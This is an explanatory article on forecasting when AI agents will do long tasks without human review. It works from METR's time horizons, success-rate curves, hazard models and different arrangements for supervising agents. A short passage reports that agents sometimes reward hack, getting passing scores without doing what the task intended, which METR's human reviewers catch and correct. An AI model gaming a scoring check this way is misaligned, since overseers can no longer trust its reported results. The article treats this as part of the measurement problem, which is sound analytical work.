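# Forecasting when AI agents will do long tasks without review, from time horizons and success rates

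## Time horizons and what it means for an agent to work unsupervised

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools over many steps, such as running a command, reading the output, editing a file and trying again. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially since 2019, and some readers of METR's chart infer from that growth when agents will do a day's or a month's work with nobody checking it. Time horizons supply only one of the several steps in that inference.

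### How METR measures a horizon

METR wanted to measure both weak and strong models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark is a set of test problems of roughly similar difficulty. Within a few years, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the benchmark then no longer distinguishes between models. METR researcher David Rein gave another reason in AXRP's September 2025 podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*: models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that are too hard for nearly everyone, yet they still struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to task length, because agents often have the skill for each step but fail to string many steps together.

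*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that start at about a minute. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems, and 66 are single decisions that take a software developer under half a minute. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task. METR has since enlarged the suite, and the version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian,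 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

To measure how long a task takes humans, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow person does not dominate. For example, times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks in the larger suite and used an expert's estimate instead.

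The people METR times on these tasks know nothing about the project beforehand. On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says that someone who does the same work every day would probably be quicker. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although they are some evidence that a task is long. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis. An "hour" of human time is therefore a fairly imprecise unit, and the imprecision affects the level of a horizon more than its growth.

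Each AI agent that METR tests combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop of action and response. In the original study, each agent attempted each task eight times. METR now makes six runs. It counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds only if it reaches a threshold that METR sets at human performance.

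METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100 percent towards zero as tasks lengthen. It plots success against the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. Rearranged, the equation that Kwa and colleagues use is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task with human time t. METR estimates the other two quantities for each agent. One is h, the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The other is the slope β, which fixes how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Release dates play no part in the fit: METR computes each agent's horizon first and only then plots it against the date on which the model came out.

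### Reading the horizons off the curve

The table gives results for an invented agent, with ten attempts per task to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Invented task | Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a configuration file | 20 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| Convert a data set | 45 minutes | 10 | 80% |
| Find a flaw in a small web service | 45 minutes | 6 | 80% |
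| Add a feature to an unfamiliar program | 3 hours | 9 | 50% |
| Train a classifier to a target accuracy | 3 hours | 1 | 50% |
| Speed up a simulation | 12 hours | 4 | 20% |
| Break a weakened cipher | 12 hours | 0 | 20% |
| Rebuild a program from its documentation | 27 hours | 1 | 10% |

The best-fitting curve for these results has h = 3 hours and β = 1, so the 50 percent horizon is three hours. The 80 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80 percent. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80 percent, the term in brackets is one quarter, so the horizon is a quarter of three hours, or 45 minutes.

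The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the slope. An agent with the same three-hour 50 percent horizon would have an 80 percent horizon of only 11 minutes if its curve were flatter, with β = 0.5, and 90 minutes if β were 2. In the original study, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons.

The invented agent's nine successes on one three-hour task and single success on the other are more realistic than a coin toss on each would be. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Its results on the rest varied from run to run. A 50 percent success rate at a given length therefore largely reflects which tasks the agent can do, and someone about to hand over a particular task may not know which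 group it belongs to.

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

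The estimates are rough even where the curve fits well. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Fitting the curve requires both failures and successes, and the strongest models of 2026 failed at too few tasks, so in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

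Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's next round of measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's new time horizon plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week.

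### What a horizon leaves open

A three-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. Nor does running all night show that an agent has an overnight horizon. If an agent spent a week on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, METR would class that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the work among themselves.

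The more consequential misreading is that a 50 percent horizon of X hours means people can delegate tasks under X hours to AI, which METR (2026) warns against in a January note on the limits of its method. Tasks where reliability is critical and a bad result is hard to recognise are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. The invented agent reaches 98 percent only on tasks of less than four minutes, which are shorter than any in the table.

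METR also cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. If a newer agent needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take longer for a person to fix and people will save less labour than the halved count suggests. METR says that working out the actual saving would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves, which a time horizon does not measure.

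The warning matters less when a program can check whether a result is correct. A 50 percent success rate may then be enough, because the agent can retry until its result passes. But retrying is not enough for every task. The hypothetical agent would need about ten attempts on average to train the classifier, and it might never break the cipher.

### Four arrangements for supervision

Review means that a person checks an agent's actions or its result before anyone uses the result. People can organise review in several ways, which lead to very different outcomes even with the same agent and success rate. The next table covers 100 tasks of 45 minutes each, and the invented agent succeeds at 80 of them. It assumes that each task takes 50 actions and that a person who inspects a finished result never misses a fault.

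| Arrangement | What the person does | Human decisions | Failed results that go into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or refuses every action before it happens | 5,000 | 0 to 20 |
| Check of the final result | Inspects each finished piece of work before using it | 100 | 0 |
| Spot checks | Inspects one finished result in ten, at random | 10 | About 18 |
| No human check | Uses every result as it arrives | 0 | 20 |

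Approving each action takes by far the most attention and still doesn't guarantee a correct result, because 50 reasonable-looking steps can add up to a wrong answer. But unlike a check at the end, it can stop a harmful act, such as deleting a database, before it happens.

In an unsupervised run, an agent finishes a task and the result is used without a human approving, correcting or checking it. Every task in the last row is an unsupervised run. With spot checks, the 90 tasks whose results nobody opens are also unsupervised runs, but the person still learns from the other ten roughly how often the agent fails, and can go back to checking everything if the failure rate rises.

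Automated monitoring can continue when no human checks the work. Software tests can reject a faulty result, a second model can screen actions, and access limits can keep the agent away from anything valuable. How useful these safeguards are depends on how often they are wrong, and METR's practice gives some reason for caution. METR designs its tasks so that a program can score them, but it still searches the runs for reward hacks, cases in which an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The published horizons therefore rely partly on human review, even though they describe agents working alone.

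Finishing a task without help is a weaker condition than running unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That standard requires no intervention, meaning no human message, correction or stop during the run, so an agent can meet it even if a researcher reviews all its output afterwards. Researchers often have good reason to do that review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

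### The forecasting argument

Kwa and colleagues encouraged a reading in terms of autonomy when they wrote that the trend points, in under a decade, to agents that "independently complete" much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. Others have gone further. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes influential forecasts on which agents should, by 2027, autonomously accomplish tasks that would take humans years, and he objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. To get from METR's curve to a date for long unsupervised runs, a forecaster needs five premises:

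1. The fitted curve gives the horizon at the success rate that matters for the work in question, which may be far above 50 or 80 percent.
2. The growth of horizons continues at a rate that past data reveal.
3. Results on test tasks carry over to real work, either directly or after a known discount.
4. There is some success rate at which review costs more than it saves.
5. People stop reviewing once agents reach that rate.

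If all five hold, the date is a matter of arithmetic. Let H be today's 50 percent horizon on test tasks, L the length of task that the forecast is about, and D the doubling time, the time in which the frontier horizon doubles. Let k be the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the horizon at the required success rate, and w the real-work ratio, which is the horizon on test tasks divided by the horizon on real work at the same success rate. If k and w stay constant, the wait is

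D × log₂(L × k × w / H)

Suppose the invented agent, with H at three hours, has a target of an eight-hour working day. At a required success rate of 50 percent, and with no discount for real work, its horizon has to double 1.4 times. At 80 percent, k is 4 and the horizon has to double 3.4 times. At 98 percent, k is 49 and it has to double 7 times. If horizons on real work are also four times shorter than on test tasks, two more doublings are needed. With an invented doubling time of six months, the wait for the same agent and trend grows from under nine months at 50 percent without the discount to about four and a half years at 98 percent with it.

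The premise that review becomes uneconomic at some success rate enters this calculation through k, which determines the rate the forecaster must look up. That rate varies with the kind of work, because a failed draft costs less than a failed payment system. The formula has no term for the premise that people stop reviewing once agents reach that rate. A law or a wary customer can keep a reviewer in place long after review stops paying for itself. People can also stop reviewing early, out of haste or misplaced trust, in which case unsupervised runs begin before the calculated date and fail more often than the calculation allowed for.

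## The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons

METR reads the 50 and 80 percent horizons off the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on the slope β.

That curve gives the chance of success on a task of human time t as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. The gap is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which on this curve are (h/t)^β. At the 50 percent horizon the odds are one to one. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, so (h/t80)^β = 4, and therefore

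t80 / t50 = 4^(−1/β)

Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^β, where β is the slope. Going from a 50 percent chance of success (even odds) to 80 percent (four to one) therefore takes 2/β halvings, or two if β is 1.

### Claude Opus 4.5

METR's first result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the original suite, had an unusually wide gap. The 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, and the 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes. Their ratio is nearly 11, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.59. The curve is so flat that predicted success is only about 97 percent for a one-minute task but still a third for a 16-hour task.

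OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in the same month, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the same suite, well behind Opus 4.5, and an 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes, slightly ahead of it. The two models' success curves cross at about 48 minutes, where both succeed roughly 74 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 has the higher success rate on tasks longer than that, which is consistent with The Decoder's conclusion in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model is strong mainly on longer tasks.

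Opus 4.5 was not necessarily worse at half-hour tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at long tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part for short tasks, where the agent's results haven't changed. The note also describes the 80 percent horizon as something of an afterthought that METR included to check the main result.

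### The ratio across successive models

METR plots both horizons on its tracker page. The table gives them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, measured on the larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro held or shared the record for the 50 percent horizon when METR measured it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is included because its 80 percent horizon was longer than that of the 50 percent record holder. The last two columns are computed from the two horizons.

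| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 min | 6 min | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.68 |
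| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at most 0.84 |

The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon stayed between 5 and 7 until the summer of 2025, rose to 10 by February 2026, and then fell to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table supports only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, which is beyond the suite's reliable range. METR's own figure from May for that model's 80 percent horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, though a later account puts it at about four hours.

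Even the widening is less certain than it looks. The table's values down to GPT-5.2 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve a little too flat. For Opus 4.6, the correction changed the 50 percent horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon from 1 hour 3 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio between them fell from 14 to 10, although the model's results had not changed. The earlier ratios in the table are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

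### What moves the gap besides reliability

A wide gap may partly reflect an erratic agent, but a few odd failures on very easy tasks can also produce one. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises a curve when outcomes it rated very unlikely occur. A failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand adds about ten times as much to the penalty as a failure at even odds. Fitting reduces the penalty by flattening the curve, which raises the predicted chance of failure on easy tasks and widens the gap.

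In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tested how much failures on short tasks affect the horizons by counting every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on short tasks had therefore accounted for more than half of the tenfold gap between the two horizons. Opus 4.6 was the only model tested whose 50 percent horizon fell much, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the suite, where there are few longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

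Single tasks matter a lot at that upper end. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite. The best models' 50 percent horizons fell in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60 percent of the tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic was wary of training its models in hacking. If so, a decision about one subject lowered the horizon and changed the slope for software work in general.

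METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of the 31. Switching to the larger suite lengthened Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon by 11 percent and its 80 percent horizon by more than half, from 27 to 42 minutes. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon fell from nearly 11 to under 8.

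Errors in the human times also widen the gap. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses within a factor of four. If METR lists a two-hour task at 20 minutes, an agent's failures on it count as failures on short work. The opposite error counts successes on short tasks as successes on long ones. Both errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50 percent horizon.

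METR tried to undo the effect by adding more random error to the times, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to times with no error. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6 instead of 10. The method is unreliable, since the same amount of added error sometimes left the 50 percent horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. But both the correction and the experiment with short tasks suggest that the real gap is probably narrower than the published one.

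### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Moss reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), which reanalysed METR's data with item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. The method gives each student an ability, and each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Moss let a task's difficulty depend on both how long it takes a person and a random part, because two tasks that take a person an hour aren't necessarily equally hard for an AI.

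The random part was large. A task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. Because of this spread, "80 percent success at one hour" can refer either to a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical case, or to a one-hour task picked at random, the marginal case.

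At 50 percent the two definitions agree, because hard tasks lower the average exactly as much as easy ones raise it. At 80 percent they differ, because success cannot rise above 100 percent, which leaves easy tasks less room to raise the average than hard ones have to lower it. Suppose an agent with β = 1 succeeds 80 percent of the time on an average task of some length, and that half the tasks of that length are as hard as ones 4.7 times longer and the other half as easy as ones 4.7 times shorter. The agent succeeds on about 46 percent of the hard half, a drop of 34 points, and 95 percent of the easy half, a gain of 15, so it succeeds on about 70 percent overall. For it to succeed 80 percent of the time on a random task, the tasks have to be a good deal shorter.

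The marginal 80 percent horizon is shorter than the other by roughly an order of magnitude, according to Moss. The difference was larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose marginal horizon was less than one minute, compared with 21 minutes for the other. For the best models in the data, the marginal horizon was around six minutes. Moss found that surprisingly short but defensible, since models often need a few rounds of correction to get a task exactly right.

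Moss at first took METR's figures to be typical horizons and concluded that they overstate about tenfold the length of tasks agents can do with 80 percent success. Kwa replied under Moss's post that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, hard and easy together. The spread in difficulty has already flattened METR's curve. Moss conceded that "typical" was the wrong label but did not agree that METR's figure is a proper marginal estimate. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model using the marginal definition, and his 80 percent horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry said his results differ from Moss's because Moss's model treats errors in the guessed human times as differences in difficulty, while his own handles timed and guessed tasks separately.

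Kwa's point seems right, and a forecaster who divided METR's 80 percent horizon by ten would discount for the same spread twice. Moss's distinction is still useful to someone deciding what to delegate. If they know only that a task would take a person 40 minutes, the marginal horizon applies. If they know the work well enough to tell that the task is typical of its kind, they can expect a higher success rate than METR's curve gives.

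*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a much narrower gap with a related method. It pooled results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations). An item-response model estimated each task's difficulty only from which AI models had solved it, and *BRIDGE* then used METR's human completion times to convert difficulty into hours. On this scale, the best models of late 2025 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 3.

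The ratio differs from METR's at least partly because of the method. METR places a task on the time axis according to how long people took. Liu and colleagues place it according to how hard AI models found it, so a one-hour task that most models fail counts as a longer task. This removes much of the scatter that flattens METR's curve and brings the result closer to Moss's typical horizon. They also count one of METR's tasks as solved if the model succeeded in at least half its runs, which hides some of the variation between attempts. A factor of 3 is therefore too optimistic for someone who knows only how long the task takes people.

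The results also vary with the kind of work. The 80 percent horizon was 54 minutes on METR's tasks, 44 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 20 minutes on GDPval. Success also falls much more gradually with difficulty on GDPval. GDPval has no automatic scoring, so another AI model graded the answers, and inconsistent grading may be part of the reason the decline is so gradual.

### Slope or level

Whether the gap will widen depends on how agents are improving. If the level of an agent's success curve rises, its odds of success increase by the same factor on tasks of every length, so the curve shifts to the right and both horizons grow in proportion. If the slope becomes flatter, the odds on very short tasks stay the same, but success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. Both horizons then grow, but the 50 percent horizon grows faster.

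The invented agent has β = 1, a 50 percent horizon of three hours and an 80 percent horizon of 45 minutes. Its odds of success on a one-minute task are 180 to 1. If the slope flattens to 0.8 and those odds stay the same, the 50 percent horizon rises to 11 hours and the 80 percent horizon to just under two hours. If the level rises instead and the slope stays at 1, a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours comes with an 80 percent horizon of two and three quarter hours. The distinction matters even more for distant dates, because at a slope of zero success would no longer depend on task length and the 50 percent horizon would be infinite, whereas a rising level keeps it finite.

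The models of late 2025 made flattening look plausible, as the implied β in METR's figures fell from 0.86 for o3 to 0.60 for Opus 4.6. One commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, called this a big break in the trend, because the two horizons had previously moved together. Liu and colleagues had noticed something similar earlier. In their data, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were not much better than their contemporaries at 80 percent, and o3 was behind the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest that extended reasoning helps more with tasks a model sometimes solves than with making success reliable. METR's measurements contradict this for o3, whose gap between the two horizons was the narrowest of any record holder up to then. Liu and colleagues had no runs of o3 on METR's tasks, so the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks.

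The evidence for a common slope is better. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting its data by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. Similarly, in *How to game the METR plot*, Goel recovered the same exponential trend in 50 percent horizons using only each model's overall score and a fixed β of 0.7. Neither result proves that slopes are constant, but they mean that METR's data give little reason to believe in a lasting change. A steady flattening is also hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the steepest slope in the table and came just a month after the model with the flattest.

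### What the gap does to a forecast

If the slope β stays constant, the 80 percent horizon trails the 50 percent horizon by 2/β doublings at every task length. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is about nine months if the 50 percent horizon is 5 times the 80 percent horizon, and about thirteen months if it is 10 times. Most of the uncertainty over this ratio therefore changes the delay by only a few months.

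METR's figures support this so far. The 50 percent horizon reached one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The 80 percent horizon reached one hour ten to twelve months later, between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, and eight months later Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon fairly close to that.

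If growth is steadily exponential, the dates from Moss's two definitions also differ by a fixed amount of time. In that case, Moss expects agents to do month-long tasks at 80 percent success in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one. If growth accelerates, the gap shrinks to between 11 and 14 months. The two definitions differ more than tenfold on what agents can do today, and this moves the date by one to two years.

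A slope that keeps changing would distort the forecast more, because the delay between the two horizons would then grow with the length of the task. Liu and colleagues give a doubling time of about six months for both horizons in their text, but seven months in the caption to their chart of the 80 percent trend. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every six months and the 80 percent horizon every seven, the ratio between them would double every three and a half years. With a starting ratio of 3, the 80 percent horizon would reach a task five doublings beyond today's 50 percent horizon about 16 months after the 50 percent horizon did, instead of nine or ten.

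METR's series of reliable 80 percent horizons is too short to measure that difference. Between August and December 2025, METR published 80 percent horizons of 27, 32 and 27 minutes for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 on the original suite. Extrapolating from those three would have predicted no progress, but by May 2026 METR had measured an 80 percent horizon of more than three hours. It is safer to extrapolate the 50 percent horizon and subtract a gap estimated from many models together.

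## Estimating horizons at 95 or 99 percent success

METR's formula also gives horizons at 95 or 99 percent success, but there are few failures to fit near the top of the curve, so the result depends mostly on the curve shape the forecaster assumes.

### Too few failures to measure

Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR made 50 percent its main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate. At 99 percent, nearly all the information comes from rare failures. An agent would have to succeed in about 300 independent attempts in a row for us to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time.

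METR's suite is too small to estimate horizons at 95 or 99 percent success. Only a fraction of its 228 tasks are close to any given length, and six runs of one task are weaker evidence than single runs of six different tasks. Faulty tasks also matter more at these success rates. If the scoring program for one short task in a hundred rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent will score only 99 percent on the short tasks.

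### Three accounts of how success declines

The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Ord (2025) proposes that the hazard is constant, so that each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, carries the same risk. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

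If the hazard is constant, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of h, the 90 percent horizon a seventh and the 99 percent horizon a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten. Using METR's doubling time at that point, seven months, Ord calculated that the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did.

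Ord drew this curve over METR's results and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He did not test the fit formally, and later measurements are evidence against it. If the hazard were constant, the 50 percent horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon, but METR's published ratios are mostly between 5 and 10.

A Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines fail, allows the hazard to change. The chance of success is

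S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s stretches the curve along the time axis and κ sets its shape. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard because Weibull curves fitted to METR's data had a κ below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. He concluded that agents do better than a constant hazard implies on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

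METR's log-logistic curve can be explained without the idea of hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their scores. If the agent's score is h and the task's score is the time t it takes a human, the odds of success are h/t, which is METR's curve with a slope of 1. On this account, agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, not because there are more minutes in which something can go wrong.

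To compare the three accounts, suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. With a constant hazard calculated from the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is 16 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or 14 minutes. A log-logistic curve through both horizons has a slope β of 0.84. A 99 percent success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so this curve's 99 percent horizon is 16 hours × 99^(−1/0.84), or about 4 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two horizons has κ = 0.69 and gives a 99 percent horizon of 2 minutes.

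| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 29 min | 22 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s | 4 s |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves' 99 percent horizons differ only twofold here because both curves pass through the same 80 percent horizon. When both are fitted freely to METR's data, Ord reports that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. He calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

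The inputs are also uncertain. The example uses the horizons of Claude Mythos Preview, and its 50 percent horizon of 16 hours is only a lower bound. If that horizon were actually 24 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the 99 percent horizon would be 21 minutes with a constant hazard and less than two minutes with the log-logistic. The 4-minute and 14-minute estimates also both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models. In that range, a tiny change in an agent's success rate could move its 99 percent horizon from 2 minutes to 30, or back.

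Mahendrakar argues in *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026) that the 50 percent trend barely depends on which account is right, but that every high-reliability forecast depends on it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, summarises this preprint's view that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data. In the example, all three curves go through the 50 percent horizon, close to where METR has both successes and failures, so they agree on how fast it grows. At 99 percent, the horizon trails the 50 percent horizon by 6.1 doublings under the constant hazard, 7.8 under the log-logistic and 8.8 under the Weibull. With a doubling time of four months, those delays are 24, 31 and 35 months. At 99.9 percent, they are 38, 47 and 55 months. These delays are constant only if the curves keep their shape as agents improve.

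### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Zhao's main result is that Ord's newer conclusion does not follow from the data. A curve of success against task length cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a changing hazard.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 16 hours on the easy half of the tasks and one hour on the hard half. It then succeeds at 96 percent of the easy one-hour tasks and 50 percent of the hard ones, or 73 percent overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 73 percent success rate at one hour would mean 8 percent at eight hours. The agent actually succeeds at 36 percent of eight-hour tasks, because it still completes 71 percent of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the hazard on each task fell sharply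 after the first hour.

Demographers have long known this effect from death rates, which can appear to level off in old age because the frailest people die first. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the effect might apply to agents. Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less exactly equals the average of some mix of constant-hazard curves. Almost every slope in METR's published results is in that range.

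Zhao then lets the hazard change within tasks. In this model, all tasks share a Weibull shape k, and each has its own difficulty multiplier. Any k of at least β can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β, so the agent in the example, whose slope is 0.84, could have a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. In a simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of varying difficulty, Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to the results and got a κ of 0.53, even lower than the typical value that had persuaded Ord.

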